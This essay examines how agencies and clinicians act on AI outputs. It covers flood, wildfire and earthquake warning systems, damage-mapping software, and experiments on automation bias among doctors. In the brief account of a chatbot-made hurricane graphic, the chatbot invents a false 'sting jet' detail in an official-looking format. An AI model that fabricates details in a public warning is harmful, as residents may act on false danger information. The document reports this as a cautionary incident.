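If the forecasting system gives a 5% chance of flooding in conditions that lead to a flood 20% of the time, the agency does not evacuate and loses $2 million on average, when evacuating would have cost $1 million. If the system gives a 20% chance when the true rate is 5%, the agency spends $1 million to avoid an average loss of $500,000. Nineteen out of 20 of those evacuations are unnecessary, and residents may ignore the next warning.

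Some large errors do no harm because they don't change the agency's decision. If an agency evacuates at any probability above 20%, a system that says 40% when the true rate is 80% is badly wrong, but the agency evacuates either way. The agency therefore needs to know whether the system's probabilities are right near its own threshold, which it cannot learn from an average accuracy score. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that in practice users choose a threshold from past performance. If the agency checked old forecasts and found that "5%" usually meant 20%, it could act at 5%.

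False alarms do not prove that a warning system is bad, because an agency that correctly acts on a 10% chance will see nothing happen nine times out of ten. But false alarms can make people less likely to obey later warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith include the share of people who comply when calculating how high the probability should be before an agency warns. The best threshold is still C ÷ L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent, if that share is fixed, but the agency should wait for a higher probability if false alarms reduce it.

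The effect can be large. If all probabilities are equally common, a simplification that Roulston and Smith also use, and the share of people who comply equals the share of past warnings that came true, the best threshold for a C ÷ L of 10% is about 37%. This figure is only an illustration, because real disasters are much rarer than the calculation assumes and compliance probably doesn't match past accuracy so exactly.

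An agency can apply its own threshold for acting only if it receives a probability. NOAA compared a set of 14 coarse forecasts, which together give a probability, with a single finer forecast that gives only a yes or no. For forecasts three or more days ahead, every user did better with the set, whatever the ratio between the cost of protecting against an event and the loss that protection would prevent. The comparison used pressure patterns high in the atmosphere and models that are now old, but the reason for the result still applies. Much of the AI that agencies buy sends only an alarm, so whoever set up the software has already chosen the threshold, and it may suit a different agency.

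### River floods

Google's Flood Hub is a free website that shows river forecasts up to a week ahead. A neural network predicts each river's flow from weather forecasts and facts about the river basin, such as its size and slope. Because the network was trained on data from thousands of rivers with gauges, it can make forecasts for rivers without them. Google compares the predicted flow with a danger level, and local authorities or aid organisations decide how to respond. India's Central Water Commission began working with Google on flood warnings in 2018. Aid organisations such as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, have used such forecasts in Nigeria to pay families before a flood.

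Under the cost-loss rule, a charity and a government should use different thresholds for acting on flood forecasts for the same river. A charity that gives money to poor families can act when a flood is less likely, because the money still does some good if the river stays low. A government that evacuates a town should wait until a flood is more likely, because it wastes nearly everything it spends if no flood comes.

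*AIFL* (2026), a paper on a rival to Google's flood model, compares the two at 1,218 river gauges between 2021 and 2024. One of its measures, Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is the fraction by which a model's squared errors are smaller than those of a baseline that always guesses the river's average flow. Google's model had a median of 0.624, so its squared errors were 62% smaller than the baseline's at a typical gauge. The rival's median was 0.518, and Google's model was better at 57% of the gauges.

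Squaring the errors gives extra weight to large ones, which often happen at high water. But the measure covers every day of the year and doesn't count floods missed or wrongly predicted. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Nearing and colleagues, mostly Google researchers, came closer to what an agency needs. They tested the model on rivers whose records they had left out of its training and scored how well it predicted floods of a given rarity. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading European global system's same-day estimates.

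A river can rise past the danger level at a gauge without flooding any homes. There is little data on how often officials have acted on Flood Hub's forecasts or how many of the people in danger moved in time.

### Wildfire cameras

Cal Fire's staff check each camera alert before they send crews, so they make two decisions with very different costs. Suppose looking at a flagged image takes $1 of staff time, sending a fire engine costs $1,000, and reaching a real fire ten minutes sooner saves $50,000 on average. Looking at an image is then worthwhile if the chance that it shows a fire is above one in 50,000, but sending an engine is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in 50.

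An agency can sensibly accept software whose alarms are nearly all false, as long as its staff have time to check each one carefully. It should also send crews on weaker evidence of smoke when the weather is hot and windy, because a fire that starts then does far more damage in its first ten minutes. But the software is also most likely to mistake blowing dust for smoke on those days.

Power companies have their own reason to pay for cameras, because their lines start some of the worst fires and they can be liable for the damage. Pacific Gas and Electric, northern California's main supplier, agreed in 2019 to pay $13.5 billion to people who had lost homes or relatives in fires linked to its equipment. A utility can therefore justify putting a camera on a hill where the fire service alone could not. Utilities also use the images for different decisions, such as whether to cut the power to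 a line so that crews can work near it.

Laboratory test results for smoke detection software are hard to apply to a command centre. Dewangan and colleagues (2022) built a collection of nearly 25,000 images from fixed cameras in southern California, which researchers use to train and compare detection software. Each sequence covers about 40 minutes before a fire starts and 40 minutes after, so roughly half the images contain smoke. Because almost no images from cameras in service contain smoke, software whose alarms are 90% correct on the test images could produce mostly false alarms in service.

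Figures from the field count the fires found but not the false alerts. It is also unclear how much damage the early alerts prevent. Cal Fire already aims to keep 95% of its fires to ten acres or less, so most of the benefit must come from the few that would otherwise have grown larger. Comparing fires found by camera directly with fires reported by phone would be misleading, because cameras tend to be first in remote places where few people are around to call. Researchers could instead compare similar areas before and after they got cameras.

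### Maps of damaged buildings

After a storm or an earthquake, an agency needs to know quickly which buildings are damaged. Software can estimate this from satellite, aircraft or drone pictures, usually by sorting buildings into categories such as undamaged, badly damaged or destroyed. Analysts at FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, use such software to narrow down the buildings they have to examine by eye. Officials still decide where to send search teams and who gets money.

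Robinson and colleagues, a Microsoft team, ran one of the few field tests with the American Red Cross after a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. People labelled some of the buildings in new satellite images, and a model learned from those labels and classified the rest, which took less than two hours per image. Compared with data later collected on the ground, the model found 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it flagged were damaged.

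These error rates are good enough for deciding which streets volunteers should visit first, but not for deciding which families get help at all, because one damaged home in five would be left out. Families can report their own losses, just as Californians can phone in a fire, but this works only if the agency still has staff to take the call and an inspector to send.

Speed can matter more than accuracy while people are still trapped. After recent US disasters, drone teams have sent in up to 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than experts on the scene could look through. Manzini and colleagues at Texas A&M University therefore built software to assess buildings from drone images. During the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, which is fast enough to be useful but doesn't tell us how often the assessments were right.

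The labels that researchers use to judge such software are unreliable. In another study, Manzini and colleagues compared damage labels made from satellite images with labels made from drone images of the same 15,814 buildings. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels understated the damage. Software could therefore score 100% against the satellite labels and still understate the damage.

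#### One Concern

Some agencies have wanted a damage map before anyone could photograph the damage. In the late 2010s, One Concern sold software that used machine learning to predict earthquake damage block by block. The company claimed it could do this with 85% accuracy within 15 minutes of an earthquake.

In August 2019, Sheri Fink reported in The New York Times that an emergency planner in Seattle had viewed an earthquake simulation from the company One Concern in which a Costco store appeared in grey, with no damage estimate. Hundreds of people might have been inside. One Concern acknowledged that the simulation had missed many commercial buildings because it relied largely on residential census data. Fink also reported that the company had exaggerated what its software could do and had kept outside experts from reviewing its methods. One Concern disputed the article.

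Even if the 85% figure had been true, a city would have learned very little from it. If an earthquake damaged 15% of buildings, a map that showed every building as undamaged would also be 85% accurate. The planner in Seattle found the gap because he knew the city, but a city that seldom has large earthquakes can't check the predictions on its own buildings and can only ask how accurate they were in past earthquakes elsewhere.

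### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Android phones contain a motion sensor that can detect the fast, weak waves at the start of an earthquake. If many stationary phones detect them at once, Google's server estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude and warns people before the slower, destructive waves reach them. It sends a quiet "Be Aware" notification where it expects weak shaking. Where it expects moderate or stronger shaking, it sends a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the user has silenced the phone. Nobody approves the alerts before they are sent, because there are only seconds to spare.

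On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Turkey at 4:17 in the morning, and another large one followed that day. More than 55,000 people died. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system put the first earthquake at between 4.5 and 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. Because of this underestimate, Google sent its loud alert to 469 phones, although ten million people could have received it, some with 35 seconds' warning. About half a million got a quiet notification, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

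Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". More than two years after the earthquake, the company gave its full explanation in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which attributed the failure to limitations of the detection algorithms. When the researchers reran the first earthquake through revised algorithms, the system produced ten million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones.

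Such a re-run is weak evidence, because the engineers knew the right answer when they made the changes. But other methods suggest a better warning was possible on the day. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that Earthquake Network, a much smaller phone app, detected the same earthquake within about 12 seconds from the motion of only 20 phones. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the earthquake through EPIC, an algorithm for conventional seismic stations. EPIC also underestimated the magnitude, but its early estimates were around 7, high enough to warn people over a large area.

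The failure may have involved no machine learning, though many accounts treat it as a failure of AI. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes software on the phone that looks for sudden changes in motion and a server that compares the pattern of triggered phones with possible earthquakes. Neither step, as described, uses a trained model. By contrast, the phone app MyShake uses a neural network to recognise earthquake-like motion, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Real-World Accelerometer Data Quality* (2024). Google's algorithms are proprietary, as TechSpot points out, so outsiders cannot confirm whether its system uses machine learning. The episode is relevant to AI either way, because people in places like Gaziantep were depending on an automatic warning whose accuracy in large earthquakes nobody outside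 the company could check.

#### The next test

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 tested the revised system on an event its engineers had not seen. Mousavi and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, calculate that the quiet notification could have arrived before the shaking for 90% of the people who felt the earthquake, with a median warning of 56 seconds. The loud alert covered an area containing only about 117,000 of the roughly eight million people who experienced moderate shaking, and it arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking did.

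The cause was another underestimate, although a small one. The system's final magnitude estimate was 6.04, so it made the area for loud alerts too small. In the blog post *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Google's Stogaitis (2025) gives the typical error of the system's first magnitude estimate as 0.25. A smaller error in this earthquake left most of the people at risk without the alarm designed for them. Stogaitis also lists the earthquake as a success and says that people in moderate to strong shaking had up to 20 seconds' warning. Mousavi and colleagues report that those people got the quiet alert. They concede that the alert, which came at lunchtime, would have failed to wake most people at night.

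Users' trust depended heavily on timing. Of the 67,056 people who answered a survey attached to the alert, half said it came before the shaking, and those who got it afterwards were much more likely to say they would trust the system less in future. These people chose to respond, so the sample isn't representative. False alarms seem to reduce trust less. Stogaitis reports that 79% of people who got an alert but felt nothing still found it very helpful. However, people may be less forgiving of a false alarm that sends them to an evacuation centre for the night than of one that has them take cover under a table for a few seconds.

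In June 2026 the system alerted 11.4 million phones when two earthquakes struck Venezuela, which has no official public warning system, according to Vanguardia's *Segundos de vida... El día en que Google salvo a millones*. The Straits Times' *How some Venezuelans’ Android smartphones warned of deadly quakes* describes hundreds of grateful posts and unverified videos. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi calls such videos and comments some of the most robust evidence that the system worked. They are good evidence that many people got a warning in time, but they cannot show what share of those in danger the system reached, because people who got no warning had no alert to film, and some of them died.

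Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems. Harold Tobin, who directs the earthquake monitoring network of the US Pacific Northwest, asked the BBC whether some countries would decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to". Building a network of seismic stations takes years and a lot of money, and a free service makes it easier to put off. A government that put it off for this reason would be relying on Google without having bought anything or signed a contract.

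### Alerts drafted by chatbots

When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf Coast in October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama wanted people in his county to take the danger seriously. He asked a chatbot for a graphic and published one that showed where a "sting jet" of violent wind might hit the coast. The graphic was wrong; meteorologists usually use the term for a feature of winter storms at higher latitudes. Laura Myers, a disaster specialist at the University of Alabama, said that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". Myers heard the story from a meteorologist and told it to the news site Grist, which does not name the county. There is no sign of how many people saw the graphic or acted on it.

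The error came from the chatbot rather than the forecast. The county had access to the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for Isaias throughout, but the chatbot added a false detail to them in a format that looked official. Nobody with the knowledge to spot the mistake checked the graphic first.

Duggins (2026), in *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*, reports that before a storm, the emergency manager of Mobile County told residents to get their updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Is it AI?* (2026) lists among recent AI mistakes a Weather Service graphic, since retracted, that forecast wind gusts in the invented towns of "Whata Bod" and "Orangeotild". The article is mainly about a map of suspected arson attacks that DeKalb County in Georgia gave to the press, which had roads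 in the wrong places and odd characters in one street name. Two experts thought AI might have made the map. The fire chief believed that somebody had taken it from Google, and the county would not say whether AI was involved.

#### Why staff use chatbots their agencies forbid

Most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, Grist reports, but the experts it interviewed were all sure that many staff do. Jeannette Sutton, a University at Albany researcher who trains officials to write alerts, says people in her sessions often show her good alerts they have drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. Sarah Miller, who also teaches emergency management, says staff use free or personal accounts. Surveys have asked hospital staff about unapproved AI, but the only evidence for emergency agencies is the impressions of their trainers.

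An agency may have reason to ban chatbots even when its staff would find them useful. A false warning damages the agency's reputation with people it will need to persuade next time, and a ban rarely gets in the way because most counties seldom send alerts. But the person on duty in an emergency may have written one alert in her career, years after her training, and now has to write another while the phone rings. A chatbot is free and takes seconds. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, thinks that in such a situation "the AI is probably gonna do a better job than you are". He would let a chatbot draft a warning but would want to decide himself whether to send it.

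Alerts that people write without AI are often poor. Before the Montecito mudslide in California, which killed 23 people, officials told residents of a voluntary evacuation zone to stay alert and be ready to leave, when most of them should have left at once. Grist describes a less deadly example from San Juan County, New Mexico, where a flood alert told people to evacuate but did not include who had sent it, which area it covered or how to leave safely. Sutton ran the alert through a model built by the company EM1, and the model added the county's name and a warning not to walk or drive through floodwater.

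The model also left blanks for the location of the flood, the area to evacuate and the source of updates, as it should have, because it did not have that information. Someone still has to fill in those blanks, and a mistake there can send people the wrong way. In the Isaias graphic, the chatbot filled in such details itself. Either tool can save an experienced manager time, but a beginner may not notice what is missing or invented.

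EM1's executives say their model already writes better alerts than almost any emergency manager. But Sutton's demonstration wasn't an independent test, because the company trained the model on her research. A well-written message may also still fail to make people move. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but so far they use its software for planning and internal preparation, and none uses it to send extreme-weather alerts automatically.

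#### Whether the public trusts them

Experts told Grist that it was too early to say how AI-written messages affect trust in government. Ginny Katz, who advises disaster officials on technology, argues that people trust what seems authentic, and that AI content does not seem authentic. In Syracuse, New York, a union sued the local government for using AI to answer non-emergency calls, but the plaintiffs were public employees, so the case is weak evidence of what residents think.

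The nearest experimental evidence comes from public health. Karinshak and colleagues (2023) showed people pro-vaccination messages written by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or by GPT-3, an early language model. Participants found GPT-3's messages more persuasive, but they rated messages lower when they were labelled as AI-written. If the same holds for emergencies, an agency that labels its AI-written alerts could lose some of the benefit of better writing, but one that hides the AI's role could lose more when people find out.

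People may respond differently to a flood warning than to a vaccination message, because they have minutes to act and can often look outside or ask a neighbour. Asking them which wording they trust would measure only their attitude. To measure reliance, researchers could send the same warning to comparable groups during evacuation drills, tell only some groups that a chatbot had drafted it, and count how many people in each group left.

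## What clinicians do when AI advice is right and when it is wrong

Researchers have run many experiments on how doctors respond to AI advice. They give doctors both right and wrong advice on cases with known answers, and count how often the doctors follow it. Nobody has yet tested whether people act differently on a flood warning when AI wrote it.

### Suggestions on scans

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the next step, such as a routine appointment or a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

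| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher, makes clear that the radiologists in both columns had a suggestion in front of them. The first column therefore does not show unaided accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, could give that impression by saying that accuracy "fell from 79.7% to 19.8%" when the suggestion was wrong. The study describes no unaided readings, so it cannot show how much of the 60-point gap arose because wrong suggestions misled radiologists and how much because right ones helped them.

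A wrong rating is also less serious than a missed cancer. If a radiologist chooses "probably benign" instead of "benign", the patient only gets an extra check. Inexperienced radiologists followed AI ratings that were too high more readily than their senior colleagues did, and these errors mostly lead to unnecessary tests.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have fully protected the very experienced readers, whereas in the mammogram experiment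 it only reduced the effect. However, 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect.

These are errors of commission, in which a doctor accepts a false alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% with AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect is real, a reader who sees no AI mark on a mammogram may search it less well than they would without the software.

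Deference is only one reason doctors change their minds after seeing AI advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists said they revised their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

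### Working software and its own mistakes

Researchers who invent an AI's mistakes may choose ones that a real system would not make. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, instead used a working program that had done well in the laboratory but did badly on X-rays of arms and hands from an Australian hospital. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. The 94 radiographers and radiography students who took part each judged up to three examinations alone, then saw a map of the areas that had influenced the program, and finally its diagnosis.

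Even this poor program raised participants' average accuracy from 52% to 61%. Accuracy rose from 49% to 63% where the program was right and fell from 62% to 58% where it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by about ten percentage points and qualified radiographers' by about four.

The participants' trust in AI fell during the study, from about 4 to a little over 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, although their answers had become more accurate with its help. This is another example of trust and reliance moving in different directions. The size of the benefit is doubtful, though. Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone and only three used a proper diagnostic screen. Participants' unaided accuracy at detecting fractures was hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to accept any advice.

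In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied users with more expertise. They asked 28 pathology specialists, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists first did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown to them. The percentage matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

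As with flood forecasts, a lower average error does not guarantee better decisions at a threshold. With AI, the specialists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, a specialist's estimate crossed the 25% decision threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning that specialists gave up a right answer after wrong AI advice in 38 of all 560 assessments. But the 560 include cases where the specialist's first answer was wrong or the AI was right, so the rate among cases where this error was possible must have been higher. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without AI, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different figures, and no group did the task twice without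 help.

The experiment also measured anchoring, the influence of a number people have already seen on their later estimates. In a statistical model of the specialists' final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. A specialist who estimated 20% before seeing an AI estimate of 40% would typically have ended up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold.

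Giving the AI's estimate nearly equal weight can be reasonable. If two estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, their average is the best guess, which is why weather services blend models. But the specialists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although by less. When they had only ten seconds per image, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose to 0.48. They gave up right answers no more often than before, but their average error in those cases rose from 19 percentage points to 28.

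### Chatbots as advisers

Doctors are quite willing to change their minds when a chatbot gives them a diagnosis with reasons. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient whose symptoms suggested a heart problem. The doctors answered four questions and could revise their answers after receiving advice from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man in the video, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

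Every doctor in the study received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second chance to think. The advice also depended on the version of the chatbot. The right answer to the first question was to send the patient to the emergency department, but 62% of the doctors first chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. In 2023, GPT-4 recommended the emergency department. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have reinforced the mistake most of the doctors had made.

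*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors answered 71% of questions correctly on their own and 83% with a language model. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and doctors who had been right resisted its wrong answer 65% of the time.

Doctors were more likely to adopt advice that came with a supporting citation, whether or not the advice was right. They adopted right advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. For wrong advice, the figures were 65% and 8%. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, but a citation is a poor guide to whether advice is right when doctors adopt wrong advice so much more often with one.

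#### Simulated consultations

Most of these experiments give the doctor a case with the information already collected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to a real appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

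Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 75% of consultations with AI and 62% without it. The doctors without AI were not allowed to look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller compared with doctors who could use ordinary reference works. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

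The researchers also had the assistant produce suggestions in consultations where the doctor could not see them, so they could count how often doctors made the AI's mistakes on their own. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who did not see it. The difference could be due to chance. Without this comparison, all 29 would have counted as over-reliance, though most of them might have happened anyway.

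The assistant seemed to help greatly with the hardest quarter of cases and to reduce accuracy by eight percentage points on the easiest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well doctors without AI had done on them, with only about three such consultations per case. Some cases probably counted as easy because those few doctors were lucky, which would make the doctors with AI look worse in comparison.

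#### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when a chatbot's advice to doctors contains errors. All the doctors had been trained in AI, for 20 hours according to Sánchez. They worked through six written cases and could consult the chatbot's suggestions if they wished. One group was offered unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

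The group given planted errors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it was about twice as large in those cases. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped. Sánchez reports 44 doctors, while the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50, so a few may have dropped out.

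Other experiments found effects in the same direction. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made accuracy worse than it was without help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about testing chatbots' second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

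The weakness may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the doctors' accuracy fell about equally. So a hospital that replaces a senior colleague's opinion with software doesn't necessarily create a new kind of error, though the software can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

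### The break-even error rate

These experiments make it possible to estimate how often an AI can be wrong before doctors would do better without it. Let a be a doctor's accuracy alone, r her accuracy with right advice, w her accuracy with wrong advice, and e the AI's error rate. Her accuracy with the AI is then

(1 − e) × r + e × w

This is higher than a only if

e < (r − a) ÷ (r − w)

The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose they would have been right 70% of the time without AI. The AI would then lower their overall accuracy if more than about 17% of its suggestions were wrong ((80 − 70) ÷ (80 − 20)). The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the 40 test mammograms, so the radiologists' overall accuracy would have been about 62%, eight percentage points below their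 assumed accuracy without AI.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. If they would have got 60% right, the AI could be wrong a third of the time and still do no harm overall. If they would have got 75% right, the limit falls to 8%. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better, but if they would have got 80% right alone, their limit is only about 6%, because right suggestions could improve their accuracy so little. An expert may therefore need a more accurate system than a beginner does, even though she is less easily misled.

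An AI that is more accurate than a doctor can also make the doctor less accurate. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and the doctor, working alone, in 70%. If the doctor using the AI is right in 80% of the cases where the AI is right (r = 0.80) and 20% of the cases where it is wrong (w = 0.20), she is right in 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 68%, of all cases.

The formula assumes that doctors, when working alone, do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In practice they often do not. The radiographers in Rainey's study happened to do better alone on the examinations that the program got wrong, and with their overall figures the formula gives an impossible limit of about 200%. It is safer to measure the two kinds of case separately. If G is the gain in accuracy from right advice and L is the loss from wrong advice, the AI helps when

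e < G ÷ (G + L)

| | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI | AI's error rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | 49% | 63% | 62% | 58% | 43% | 74% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 64% | 82% | 30% | 12% | 38% | 49% |

The second row is calculated from the counts that Cusacovich and colleagues published. It covers only each doctor's first diagnosis, and assumes that whenever the AI was right, a right diagnosis counted as agreement with it. The numbers are small, so the break-even rates are rough. But in both studies the AI still appears to have helped, even though it was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

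The two rows also differ in how well the clinicians did alone on the cases the AI got wrong. The Spanish doctors did badly, presumably because the same cases were hard for both them and the AI, so they could seldom have caught its mistakes. The radiographers did better, so they had more chance of correcting the program, and wrong advice made their performance only slightly worse.

AI advice can change a doctor's accuracy only when the two disagree. In the study of 46 doctors, the advice corrected 64% of the doctors' answers when only the model was right, and made 35% of them wrong when only the doctor was right. At those rates, the model would raise accuracy unless cases where only the doctor was right were more than 1.8 times as common as cases where only the model was right.

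All these calculations count every error equally, but a hospital should not, because sending home a patient who is having a heart attack does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary test. An AI can pass the break-even test and still do harm overall if the errors it adds are worse than the ones it prevents.

### When the AI does better alone

Under-reliance also reduces accuracy, and the clearest sign of it is a doctor with an AI who does worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors were given difficult written cases. Half had the usual reference sources and half also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

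The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. The researchers suggest that some asked the model poor questions, while others dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first idea. The pathologists in Rosbach's study also seemed reluctant to accept advice, right or wrong, that conflicted with their first estimate.

There have been other randomised trials of AI in open-ended diagnosis, although Sánchez describes this as the only one. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional sources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In another trial, of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they also did not clearly outperform the model alone.

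Newer models have widened the gap on written cases. In 2026 Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published a Harvard-led study of o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. On cases from the earlier GPT-4 trials, the model scored well above doctors who had used GPT-4. The researchers also gave it the records of fewer than 80 real patients at a Boston emergency department, as they stood when each patient arrived. The model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two-thirds of the patients. Two experienced doctors who read the same records did so for about half. The model's lead was smaller on records from later in the patients' stay, which contained more information.

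#### The argument against oversight

Some people conclude from such results that requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis can make patients worse off. A doctor improves on an AI only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces by rejecting its right answers. In the terms used above, the condition is

e × w > (1 − e) × (1 − r)

If a doctor reached the right answer 80% of the time when the AI was right (r = 0.80) and 20% of the time when it was wrong (w = 0.20), requiring her approval would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, she would correct its mistake in 1% of all cases and reject a right answer in 19%. Together they would be right 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the AI alone.

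As an AI improves, the main problem with having a doctor check its advice therefore changes from her accepting wrong advice to her rejecting right advice. Doctors would probably accept more of a very good system's advice, so r would rise and the loss would be smaller than this example suggests. But they would then get less practice at catching errors, so w might fall.

#### What a written case leaves out

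The main reply is that a written case omits much of a doctor's work. Somebody has already decided which questions to ask, examined the patient, noticed what mattered and left out most of what didn't. In the chest-pain study, the doctors had to spot a subtle change on a heart tracing, while the researchers described it to GPT-4 in words. The researchers doubt that this difference affected the result, because the patient's risk category would have been the same either way, but it shows how much of a doctor's work the person writing the summary can do.

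Liu and colleagues report that advanced language models score 84% to 93% on medical licensing exams but only 45% to 69% on tasks closer to clinical practice. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant had only the information that came up in the doctor's conversation with the patient. Its main suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations, and its accuracy was not clearly different from that of doctors who used it. The AI's advantage over doctors was much less obvious when somebody had to gather the facts, but this isn't evidence that an AI needs a doctor to gather them, because the cases were unusually hard and the software is now old.

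The scoring may have favoured the AI as well. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors in the GPT-4 trial had an hour for up to six cases, and graders marked their possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. A chatbot can write all this out in seconds, while a hurried doctor may leave out a point she considered, so some of the 16-point gap may reflect how much each wrote down.

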